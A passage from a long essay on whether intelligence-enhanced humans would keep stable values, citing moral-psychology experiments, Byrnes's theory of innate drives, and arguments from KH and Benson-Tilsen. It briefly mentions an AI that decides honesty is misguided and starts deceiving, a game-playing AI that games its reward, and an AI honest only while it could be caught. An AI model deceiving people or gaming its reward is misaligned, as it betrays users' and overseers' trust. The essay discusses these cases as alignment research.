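Even when the check works, people learn only that something is wrong, and Dai said it wasn't clear what they should do then. Shah suggested that people might need to be more cautious, over longer periods, and more humble about their moral views. This is sensible advice for decisions that can wait, but some choices would stop people from reflecting further. Dai worried about a future in which everyone constantly takes pleasant drugs with no side effects. The people in it would probably never check whether this was what they had wanted.

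### Why coherence isn't enough

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith raises a deeper difficulty by asking why two arguments about AI goals wouldn't also apply to humans. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI system's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but that nothing similar corrects its goals. Many different sets of goals are internally consistent. Soares adds that the first artificial minds will have many conflicting tendencies, so their eventual goals will depend on the details of how they resolve the conflicts. Human motives also conflict, and requiring them to be coherent rules out very few ways of resolving the conflicts.

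When Joan's principle about interrupted experiences ruled out stopping the duplicate, she changed the principle. She could easily have kept it and concluded that stopping a duplicate is simply killing, and she might well have done so if she had thought of her dementia patients a few minutes earlier. Either way, she would have started with the same values and ended with consistent views, and she would have had no reason to think she had made a mistake.

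Her starting judgements rule out a great deal. She is so sure that cruelty to patients is wrong that no plausible reflection would lead her to approve of it. But her judgements constrain her less in new cases, where she needs reflection, than in familiar ones, where she already knew what to think. Saying that reflection "corrects" her view of the duplicate is therefore misleading, unless there was already an answer she would have counted as right. Reflection can also remove a value altogether. A human could reason like the AI system Carlsmith imagines, which is committed to honesty until it thinks harder, decides that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and starts to deceive people.

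### Philosophers and the order of cases

If Carlsmith is right, people's conclusions might depend on accidents such as which case they consider first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of cases shifted professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Their next experiment, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether anything would reduce the effect, using 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

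Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one version, Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. The other version was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, while those who saw it second rated it 4.2. Ratings of Push and Drop differed by half a point or less between the two orders. As a result, the order strongly affected how many people gave both of their cases the same rating.

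| Participants | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among the ethics specialists could be due to chance, but their expertise clearly didn't protect them. Familiarity with the trolley problem didn't protect participants either, and neither did believing they already had a stable opinion about it.

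Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases seemed to affect them just as much.

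Philosophers' choices also depended on wording. In scenarios about a deadly disease or a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers preferred the riskier plan when the options stated how many people would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options stated how many would survive. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers do unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, so skill at avoiding one kind of error evidently doesn't prevent the other.

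The trolley results may show people seeking reflective equilibrium. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker notices that diverting the boxcar also kills one person to save five, so she judges it more harshly to be consistent. Someone who starts with the boxcar has already approved of diverting it, so she looks for a difference when she considers the hiker. Both are trying to make their judgements fit together, but they judge the boxcar case differently because of the order in which they saw the cases, which neither would endorse as a reason.

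General principles may be steadier. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who had read the cases in one order accepted that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who had read them in the other order. The later experiment found no such effect, with 59% accepting the principle in one order and 62% in the other. However, responses to another principle did shift. Among philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them less directly, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

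A minute or two of thought is a poor substitute for years of it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman find it hard to believe that the order of cases would sway Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic work on the trolley problem. But they have found no level of expertise at which order stops affecting judgments, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed their findings.

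### Whether reflection changes behaviour

People might reflect well and then ignore their own conclusions. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviewed 18 comparisons between professional ethicists and other academics. Schwitzgebel and Rust checked voting records and unpaid conference fees, sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, and listened for slamming doors at conferences. Ethicists replied to 62% of the emails, other philosophers to 59%, and professors in other fields to 58%. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries. Across 17 equally weighted measures, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

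Most of these norms are familiar, and people can recognize them without a theory of ethics, as with the rule against slamming doors. Eating meat is a better test of whether reflection extends values, because the argument against it applies people's ordinary concern about suffering to animals they never see, in a farming system that is historically new. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the other philosophers (33%) and not clearly different from the other professors (45%). Ethicists were somewhat more likely to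 say they never ate it, but reflection seems to have changed their opinions much more than their behavior.

Newer surveys are slightly more encouraging. When researchers repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues on most issues, but they disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it. The American and European samples differed more from each other than ethicists did from their colleagues, so culture or the passage of time may matter more than professional reflection. In mainland China, 368 of the 4,482 professors contacted took part in a similar survey. Ethicists there also had stricter views on vegetarianism and reported acting accordingly, but they differed from their colleagues on few other issues. These surveys don't establish whether studying ethics changes people or whether people who already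 care about animals are more likely to study ethics.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, addressed this with an experiment on 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at a Californian university. About half read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, and the rest read one about giving to charity. Each group then had a 50-minute discussion and could watch a video. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and still 52% in the other. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change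 Students' Behavior* reports no sign that the students returned to their old habits during the two months covered by the data.

The result is more convincing because Schwitzgebel expected no effect on purchases, while his two co-authors expected a substantial one. But it doesn't show that reasoning caused the effect. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, and some told their students so. Students may have been responding to a teacher they liked, or to upsetting footage of factory farms. In a follow-up with 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), everyone read the article against eating meat and only half saw a video. According to Faunalytics' summary, the students became more critical of factory farming, pledged to eat less meat and bought less of it.

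These experiments are the best evidence that an argument can lead people to apply their values to a new case and change what they do, but they are also evidence that people are easily led. The students in the first experiment heard objections in discussion, but their only assigned reading on meat argued against eating it, and a clever article for a false conclusion might have persuaded them just as much. The researchers chose the topic partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, which gave them a standard for judging where good reflection should lead. Enhanced people would have no such consensus to check their conclusions against on a question nobody had considered before.

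## The view that innate drives keep values stable

An enhanced person with a new argument and no consensus to check it against would still have feelings about its conclusion. Wei Dai's critic, who defended gut feeling against grand theories, called reflection "divergent and unsafe" and saw low-level instincts as the safety check. People can be argued into almost any conclusion, but burns still hurt and a screaming child is still upsetting whatever they conclude. If such reactions come from parts of the brain that learning can't rewrite, greater intelligence might not change them.

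Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory that could explain how innate drives would keep values stable. He developed it to understand how future AI systems might acquire decent motives. He doesn't claim that enhancing people would be safe, and the argument about enhanced people extends his work.

### Two subsystems

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are useless, like those of an untrained neural network, and experience gradually improves them. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds reactions that the genes specify directly, such as goosebumps in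 the cold and fear at the edge of a cliff. When someone is short of food, it makes them feel hungry, reduces their fertility and sensitivity to pain, and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food.

These rewards train the cortex. Suppose a hungry toddler puts several things in her mouth, including a piece of banana. The taste sets off a reward signal, which strengthens whatever patterns of thought and action came just before it. The next time she is hungry, the idea of a banana appeals to her. Later she learns to ask for one, and eventually to earn the money to buy one. Byrnes thinks that squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, and that a squirrel learns to bury nuts while a person learns to seek status because their brainstems reward different things.

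The steering subsystem also has its own crude senses. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird of prey. Genes couldn't attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because each mouse's cortex learns its own way of representing shapes, and the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will respond to birds. The reaction therefore relies on a separate, innate visual system in the brainstem. These crude senses don't explain why people feel sick with worry about debt, popularity or a professional reputation, since nothing in the steering subsystem can represent those things.

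An essay in Asterisk magazine explains Byrnes's solution. He proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. An assessor starts with connections from many neurons. The connections that help it predict the reaction stay, and the others weaken. For example, a baby laughs at tickling because its hypothalamus detects a little danger in an otherwise safe situation. The assessor for laughter gradually learns what tends to accompany this reaction. Years later, a story about a disastrous wedding speech can activate the assessor, although the hypothalamus has no concept of a wedding.

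Byrnes explains morality in a similar way. He thinks the principle that nobody should suffer needlessly strikes Joan as right largely because innate social drives make some thoughts feel good and others feel bad. In his view, she had to learn the concept of justice, but her capacity to find ideas appealing is innate. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If he is right about them, people can be intelligent without being compassionate, and making such a person more intelligent wouldn't make them compassionate.

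### What the cell atlases show

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) points out that the greatest variety of neurons is in deep regions of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different areas of the cortex mostly repeat the same types, and so do different areas within the cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to have the greatest variety because it does most of our complicated thinking, and one estimated that it might contain 1,000 types. The newer evidence comes from recording which genes are active in millions of individual cells and mapping the cells back to their places in the brain. The first complete atlases of the mouse brain made this way were published in 2023 and include thousands of types of neuron.

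Chen and Macosko describe two scaling patterns in which the number of cell types in a region grows as a power of its number of neurons (types = c × neuronsᵃ). The exponent a is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If a were, say, 0.2 in the learning subsystem and 1.2 in the steering subsystem, a learning region with 100 times as many neurons would have about 2.5 times as many types, while a steering region would have about 250 times as many.

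Chen and Macosko explain this difference by the kind of work each subsystem does. Learning is a general-purpose task, so a brain can store and process more by adding copies of the same circuits. Each innate behaviour, however, needs its own circuit. The circuit for swallowing, for example, has to make dozens of muscles contract in sequence and in time with the breath, and it can't be used to detect cold. Chen and Macosko therefore think evolution enlarged the cortex mostly by copying existing modules. The human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only about six million years, as the cells that produce its neurons multiplied more.

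The atlases support the idea that the deep regions contain much specialized, inherited machinery, but they provide less evidence about what it does. Researchers have shown that stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can cause thirst, itching, nausea or something like loneliness, and electrical stimulation of these regions has produced complex emotions in human patients. Chen and Macosko also place compassion and curiosity there, but nobody has found the cells for human compassion. Their paper is not independent support for Byrnes, since they credit him with inspiring the two-subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to his theory but describes it as far from validated in its details, and says that testing it would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

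### The argument for enhanced people

If evolution made humans cleverer by adding more of the same cortex, an enhancement might work that way too. Joan would think far better, but her hypothalamus and brainstem would stay the same. She would still dislike pain, want company and feel upset when a patient cried out.

Her drives would also keep correcting what she learned. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes says that a desire lasts only if it reflects a persistent pattern in the rewards a person gets. Otherwise the person soon unlearns it. Suppose a clever argument convinces Joan that her patients' pain doesn't matter. Each patient who screams will still upset her, and each time her conclusion will seem a little less attractive. An AI system that stops learning when its training ends has no such correction.

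The growth of the human cortex is an apparent precedent, though not a reassuring one. Humans and chimpanzees share many drives but lead very different lives. Evolution also had millions of years to adjust the drives as the cortex grew, and Chen and Macosko note that even old regions such as the midbrain have kept acquiring new cell types. Surgeons and gene editors would enlarge the part of the brain that learns without that adjustment.

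They might also be unable to avoid changing the drives, since some of the genetic variants associated with high IQ may act on the hypothalamus. Even a change confined to the learning subsystem could affect motivation, because the Thought Assessors are part of it. If Joan's assessors learned from a different set of concepts, the same drives might become attached to different things. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder illustrate the danger, since both can drastically change what people want and fear, and the inherited risk of both lies mainly in neurons of the cortex and striatum, according to Chen and Macosko.

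If Byrnes is right, Dai's critic also drew too sharp a contrast between reflection and instinct. Joan's drives influence her reasoning, because she accepts or rejects each step partly by how it feels. This should limit where her reflection can lead. But it also makes her instincts a less independent check on her reasoning, since a lack of sympathy would distort both.

### How a stronger learner could satisfy the same drives

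A drive rewards whatever sets it off, which may not be what it evolved to promote. Chen and Macosko give the example of an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by going round in circles collecting power-ups, because this scored more than finishing the race. They compare this to the way refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media exploit human drives, and warn that a powerful learner will pursue its reward ruthlessly. On this account, Joan's unchanged drives would still correct her, but towards whatever triggered the most reward, and a cleverer Joan could find triggers that nobody has thought of yet.

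People have one advantage over the boat, which had only one score to maximize. Chen and Macosko describe human drives as a system of checks and balances. A woman who lived on sweets would soon feel sick, and she might also feel ashamed and miss having dinner with friends. She would have to find something that satisfied every drive, or disable the ones that got in the way, to exploit them all together. Both are difficult for people of ordinary ability, though GLP-1 drugs already weaken some cravings. An enhanced person would find both easier. Having many drives therefore protects people better against accidental excess than against a deliberate search for ways around them.

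### Puberty and social rank

Chen and Macosko say that the steering subsystem adjusts the relative strengths of innate drives over a lifetime, in response to triggers such as puberty, body fat and dominance. They compare this to updating the variables in a computer program while its rules stay the same.

Puberty is the most familiar example of a shift in drives. At ten, Joan thought kissing was disgusting and would have refused a pill that made her want to do it. By sixteen she thought about it most of the time, and at forty she doesn't regret the change. She loved her mother and hated lies throughout. Most people have a similar history, which suggests that values can survive quite a large shift in drives, and that a person's objections beforehand don't prove the shift is bad.

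However, puberty is an old and well-tested change. It happens to nearly everyone at about the same age. The adults around them have been through it, and don't let thirteen-year-olds drive or sign contracts. If an enhancement shifted a person's drives, there might be no one who had been through that shift to advise her, and few people able to restrain her.

The effect of dominance is more worrying, because enhanced people would probably rise in rank. If rising in rank changes the strength of a person's drives, Joan's success could alter her hypothalamus ten years after an operation that left it untouched. Chen and Macosko don't say how large this effect is, or whether it occurs in humans.

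Innate drives also vary between people. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggests that there are separate innate drives to be admired and to be feared, and that each is much stronger in some people than in others. An enhancement that preserved everyone's drives would preserve these differences too, so a man who enjoyed frightening people would still enjoy it and would be more able to do it.

### Sympathy Reward

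Byrnes's account of social drives is most detailed for compassion and the wish for approval. He proposes that a single circuit, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether another person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
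|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes expects that other drives, such as love and play, have circuits of their own.

Suppose Joan sees a patient, Mr Ellis, wincing as he tries to sit up. Her brain must first register that he is a person, which it does partly through innate responses to faces, voices and movement. She then recognizes that he is in pain. Because he seems to be a friend, his pain is unpleasant for her, and easing it makes her feel better too. The strength of the feeling depends on how much his distress quickens her pulse and sharpens her attention, which roughly tracks how important he seems to her. After many such occasions, she comes to want to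 ease people's pain for its own sake.

Sympathy also works at a distance, which Byrnes explains with the example of a spider. He thinks learned associations feed into the reward itself, so that merely believing a spider is nearby feels bad. If only the sight of it were unpleasant, people would learn to solve the problem by shutting their eyes. Similarly, Joan can be troubled by the thought of Mr Ellis when she is at home that evening.

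An example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. Suppose Mr Ellis's pain is 6, and it is multiplied by 0.5 for how important he seems to Joan. His pain then gives her 3 units of discomfort. If the effort of fetching his medicine gives her 2, she will fetch it. If his importance to her falls to 0.2, his pain gives her only 1.2, and she will stay in her chair, even if she knows exactly how much he hurts and sincerely believes that pain is bad.

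Byrnes lists several ways sympathy can fail. People may not think about the sufferer at all, or may not see him as a person. They may see him as an enemy, which makes his suffering pleasant to them, or as unimportant, which makes it matter less. They may also wrongly believe he is fine. Because sympathy is unpleasant to feel, people have a motive to make these mistakes. The easiest way to stop feeling bad about Mr Ellis is to look away, and a person who can't may find reasons to think he is exaggerating or deserves to suffer.

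An enhanced Joan would probably still see Mr Ellis as a person. People feel sorry for injured dogs and helpless babies, so a large difference in ability doesn't prevent sympathy. He is less certain to remain important to her. Today Joan's patients can complain about her, make her laugh, or tell her sister that she was kind. If nothing they did could affect her, she might react to them less strongly. Ordinary people might also come to fear enhanced people and try to restrict them, which could lead the enhanced to see them as enemies.

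Joan might also misread Mr Ellis. Byrnes says that people tend to assume others would enjoy what they enjoy, especially people who don't pay much attention to others. If Joan now found daytime television unbearable, she might take it away from Mr Ellis out of kindness.

Greater ability would make it easier to help others. In the numerical example, Joan stays in her chair when Mr Ellis's importance is 0.2 and the medicine takes 2 units of effort. If relieving his pain took 1 unit, she would do it even though she cared less about him than before. But greater ability would also make it easier to avoid him or invent excuses. The result therefore depends on which becomes easier, and for people with enough money to live far from anyone who suffers, that could well be avoidance.

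### Approval Reward

Approval Reward comes from the same circuit when the other person is thinking about you. When Mr Ellis thanks Joan, his pleasure is rewarding to her because she caused it. She can get a weaker version of this reward by imagining his gratitude on her way to work. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks this is how people come to take pride in whatever their friends and heroes admire, and to see it as part of who they are. Joan's mother despised liars, so Joan is proud of being honest even when nobody could find out if she lied.

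Approval Reward also restrains sympathy. Byrnes argues that sympathy alone would push people to improve others' feelings against their will, for instance by secretly putting antidepressants in their drinks or forcing them into machines that simulate a happy life. Approval Reward pushes the other way and is usually stronger. This suggests that an enhancement could be dangerous even if it left sympathy intact. Suppose it made Joan indifferent to what ordinary people thought of her. She would seem as kind as ever, but she might end Mr Ellis's unhappiness without asking him.

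Such indifference is quite likely, because people mainly want approval from those they like or admire. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and take little notice of forty-year-olds. Enhanced people might likewise care only about one another's opinions. They might also choose companions who always praised them, as powerful people often do, and they could then learn nothing from that approval about how they were behaving.

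In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks whether kindness and honesty based on Approval Reward would survive an extreme imbalance of power. He is writing about AI systems, but much of his evidence comes from people, including himself. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. This suggests that he is honest because he could always be caught, and that a being clever enough to rule that out would have no reason to tell the truth.

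On reflection, Byrnes doubts this explanation. He dislikes the idea of someone catching him in a lie even when that person wouldn't mind, but annoying people with an opinion he is sure of hardly bothers him. He seems to fear failing by his own standard. People also try to be worthy of Jesus or a fictional hero, whose good opinion they can't gain by manipulation. Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks had great power for 30 years and remained fairly sane and humble. He concludes that some motives of this kind are robust to extreme imbalances of power, but that this is "not automatic".

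Whether pride keeps a value stable may depend on where the pride came from. Byrnes imagines a man, Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur, either because his friends admire connoisseurs or because he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then wants to be like them. Byrnes traces his own scrupulous honesty to the second kind of process, which began with a strong dislike of being confused. If Joan is honest only because her mother valued honesty, new friends with other standards might change her, but if she has always hated muddle and pretence, her honesty has a source that doesn't depend on her friends. This is plausible, but one man's introspection and the career of one prime minister are weak evidence about people with abilities nobody has yet had.

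Byrnes also warns that the same drives may not produce the same behaviour in an AI system, because human drives have always operated in human bodies and cultures, and at human speed. This warning applies less strongly to enhanced people, because they would still have human bodies and the first of them would grow up in an ordinary human culture. The concern about speed could still apply, since they might think much faster than anyone around them.

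### Whether morals come from drives or from culture

If Beren Millidge is right that people learn their most admired morals mainly from their culture, keeping an enhanced person's drives intact would not preserve her morals.

Byrnes would probably reply that culture can teach people what to admire only because they have an innate wish for approval. He accepts that the norms themselves can be almost anything. People may take pride in honesty or in ruthlessness, depending on whom they look up to. Others who study norms describe a similar mixture, in which people get their rules from those around them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have helped pass on norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological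 mechanisms for learning the local rules, obeying them and punishing people who don't.

Songbirds show how an innate drive can have learned content. The Asterisk essay explains that a young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorized song. The bird inherits the drive to match its tutor, but the tune it learns depends on the tutor. If Approval Reward works this way, Joan inherited the wish to be someone her mother would admire, and learned from her mother that this meant telling the truth.

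Sympathy is different because it has some content of its own. Children don't have to be taught to find a friend's crying unpleasant. Culture mainly affects whose suffering people care about. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of sympathy failing to respond when it should. Over the past three centuries most people went from accepting slavery to condemning it, but human drives can hardly have changed in that time, so the same drives were compatible with both opinions. Sociopaths grow up among the same rules as everyone else, but knowing the rules doesn't make them care. So neither drives nor culture seems to be enough alone.

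Even if an operation or an edited gene left every drive intact, enhanced people's morals might therefore still change, because these would also depend on whom they admired. The first enhanced children would have ordinary parents and teachers, but by their teens, if there were enough of them, they might care mainly about impressing one another.

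## The view that similar minds keep similar values

Enhanced children would still have human brains and human childhoods. Some people find this reassuring, whatever the exact roles of drives and culture, because a mind almost the same as a human's will probably care about almost the same things. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the corresponding strategy augmentation. It involves making a creature that already has good motives smarter, instead of designing those motives from scratch.

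### The case for modestly enhanced people

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmented humans pose no major "human alignment" problem, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. AI systems, even those trained to sound human, differ enormously from people in how they think and what they want, and people struggle to understand them. Yudkowsky and Soares see no particular reason to expect such large differences between ordinary people and modestly smarter ones. The enhancement could also stop once researchers were clever enough to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger.

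Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker problem remains. Members of any group may serve themselves instead of the people they work for, and this matters far more if the group's job is to create superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call it reasonable to worry about a power grab, but they expect the danger to be manageable if the group's members are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

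Much depends on who is enhanced, because people with ordinary human brains, such as Stalin, can have terrible values. Kind adults are easier to identify than kind embryos, because their families and colleagues know what they are like. However, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* optimistically estimates that editing the genes in adults' brain cells could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, partly because adults are past the best ages for learning and many cells would not receive the edits. Editing embryos could achieve more, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. The institution could wait 20 years and recruit the kindest of the grown children, but ordinary people would then have to judge the characters of people much cleverer than themselves.

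Going slowly is also hard with embryos. An adult could have one treatment and wait a year while her friends watched for changes in her. With embryos, each step takes a generation, so a plan that needs results within decades would need a few large steps instead of many small ones.

### Values as a smooth function of the mind

KH, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general argument in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge. KH assumes that a being's values are a "kinda-smooth" function of its structure, so a small change in the being makes only a small change in its values. KH also assumes that people who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values. It follows that somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies will have pretty good values too. KH makes the same argument about humanity as a whole.

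KH compares this to archery. People draw the target of right values largely around where the arrow of human development has already landed, so shooting a similar arrow in a similar way is a decent strategy for hitting it again. KH also asks you to imagine that something more intelligent must replace you. It could be you after a course in linear algebra, you after gene therapy on a single variant that affects learning, or a new mind that you train from scratch. If you like who you are, you should prefer either of the first two.

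The comparison is a good argument for starting from an existing person, but a maths course and a single edited gene are tiny changes. Editing an embryo to raise its IQ by 50 points would change a great many genetic variants.

Even if values vary smoothly with a mind's structure, a small change in structure can have a large effect on them. If you measure a change in the brain by the amount of tissue affected, a small injury in the wrong place is a small change, but it may alter someone's character. KH could answer that such an injury is a large change in structure because it has large effects. But if the effect on values determines what counts as a large change, the premise is true by definition, and a surgeon or gene editor can't use it to predict which changes are safe.

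Even a small change in values can have large consequences for someone with enough power. An archer whose aim is off by one degree misses by about 35 centimetres at 20 metres, but by about 35 metres at two kilometres. Carlsmith's extremal Goodhart argument is based on this worry, and he says nobody has yet shown that people's shared bodies, genes and upbringing are enough to answer it.

KH allows that ordinary people might not be safe. In one of its scenarios, enhanced people set up their own state, build a dome over it and kill everyone outside by polluting or flattening the land. KH says this would be very bad, but that it would still be a human future and that this matters a lot. A reader who cares more about the people outside the dome will find the argument less comforting.

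### How small changes add up

If each step changes a person's values by at most *e*, then *n* steps can change them by up to *n × e*, under any reasonable measure of the distance between two sets of values. A long series of individually safe steps can therefore add up to a dangerous change.

Suppose a scale measures how much Joan cares about strangers, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as she cares about herself). She starts at 60, with an IQ of 100. Each step raises her IQ by 7.5 points (half a standard deviation) and moves her concern for strangers up or down by 2 points. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the direction of the changes and on whether anyone corrects them.

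| Total rise in ability | Steps | Change if every step goes the same way | Typical change if directions are random | Change if every step goes the same way but people correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 7 standard deviations (IQ 205) | 14 | 28 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 13.5 standard deviations (IQ 302) | 27 | 54 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

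If every step reduces Joan's concern, it falls to 32 by the time she reaches Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations, and to 6 when her IQ is just over 300. She might not object at any point, because each new version of her would care only slightly less than the one before. The same arithmetic applies to someone who edits her own motives a little at a time.

If the directions are random and independent, increases and decreases partly cancel, and the typical change grows only with the square root of the number of steps. But the steps may well not be independent, since they would all select for the same trait. If the genetic variants that raise IQ also tend to weaken sympathy, every step will tend to reduce it. Even an average loss of half a point per step comes to 13.5 points after 27 steps, more than the typical random change.

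Correction works better. In the table's last column, Joan undoes a quarter of the accumulated change before each new step and never ends up more than 8 points from where she began. This requires a reliable record of how much she originally cared. If she instead compares herself only with her previous version and undoes a quarter of the latest change, she still loses 1.5 points per step, or about 40 points after 27 steps.

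KH gives some reasons to expect this kind of correction. Enhanced people would join existing institutions and communities, which carry human values from one generation to the next. Biological enhancement would also be slow compared with human thought, so people could think more about each step. However, an enhanced Joan might see her old concern for strangers as sentimental and refuse to restore it. And people who always corrected themselves towards their starting values would undo improvements. For example, if Europeans had done this since 1700, they would still accept slavery.

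Finally, the number of steps might have a hard limit. KH points out that the brain is difficult to enlarge much, that the gene pool contains a finite number of variants that raise intelligence, and that writing better learning methods into the genome would be very hard. If these limits stopped Joan after five steps, her concern for strangers could change by at most 10 points, even if nobody corrected anything. A ceiling of seven standard deviations would allow a change of 28 points. Benson-Tilsen would stop there by choice, because he thinks going further would add unnecessary risk. A biological ceiling would last only until someone found a way around it, and enhanced people would be the most likely to find one.

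Embryo editing could also combine many of these steps. A 50-point rise in one generation would equal nearly seven of Joan's steps, with no chance of correction between them.

### People whom society doesn't know how to raise or restrain

Enhanced people might have normal feelings and still be hard for others to deal with. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI. Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't believe all of them as stated, but that some give him real pause. One worry is that very intelligent people would be "out of distribution" for society. A teacher can usually tell when a ten-year-old is making up an excuse, because she has heard most excuses before. She might have no idea when a child far cleverer than her was lying or mistaken. Society might also be worse at teaching such people ethics, persuading them that something is dangerous,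 giving them friends and suitable work, and punishing them when they do wrong.

Benson-Tilsen also worries about who would use the technology first. Parents who ignore the reasons for caution might be unusually overconfident or unscrupulous, or keen to recruit their children to a cause. Enhanced children might become selfish or reckless if the public persecuted them. Being cleverer than everyone else might also make them too sure of their judgement about when to break rules.

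These problems could arise even if enhanced people had exactly the same emotions as their parents, so the similarity of their brains does not rule the problems out. Yudkowsky and Soares give a better answer, a well-designed institution, but ordinary people would have to design it and notice when its members were getting around the rules.

Another worry is that ability might grow faster than wisdom, as in Benson-Tilsen's example of a three-year-old with an adult's strength. He suggests that better values depend less on new ideas than on things that high intelligence may not speed up much, such as time to work through feelings, decisions about what to care about, and patient persuasion. But in *HIA and X-risk part 1* he argues that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks, and that even values depend on understanding, so greater intelligence should improve them too. Both points could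 be right, and there could still be a dangerous period if technical ability improved faster than judgement.

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's list, assuming their own IQ was 145, estimated that millions of people were cleverer and observed that almost none of them were trying to reduce the danger from AI. The reader concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence. A weakness of this argument is that many of those people may have considered the danger and disagreed about its size, or had no opportunity to help. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people with a high IQ automatically have good judgement about what matters.

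### Whether enhanced people would check one another

Millidge asks what anyone could do if a tenth of the enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths. A commenter on KH's note considers 10% a bit high and doesn't expect it, but replies that it would be fine if 1% were psychopaths, because the other enhanced people could deal with them. The commenter adds that the psychopaths would have a reason to cooperate, since they would also want someone to make AI safe. The commenter would even be happy to hand the future over to about ten clones of themselves, enhanced by two to four standard deviations. Each clone could have different genetic edits, so that no single flaw would affect all of them.

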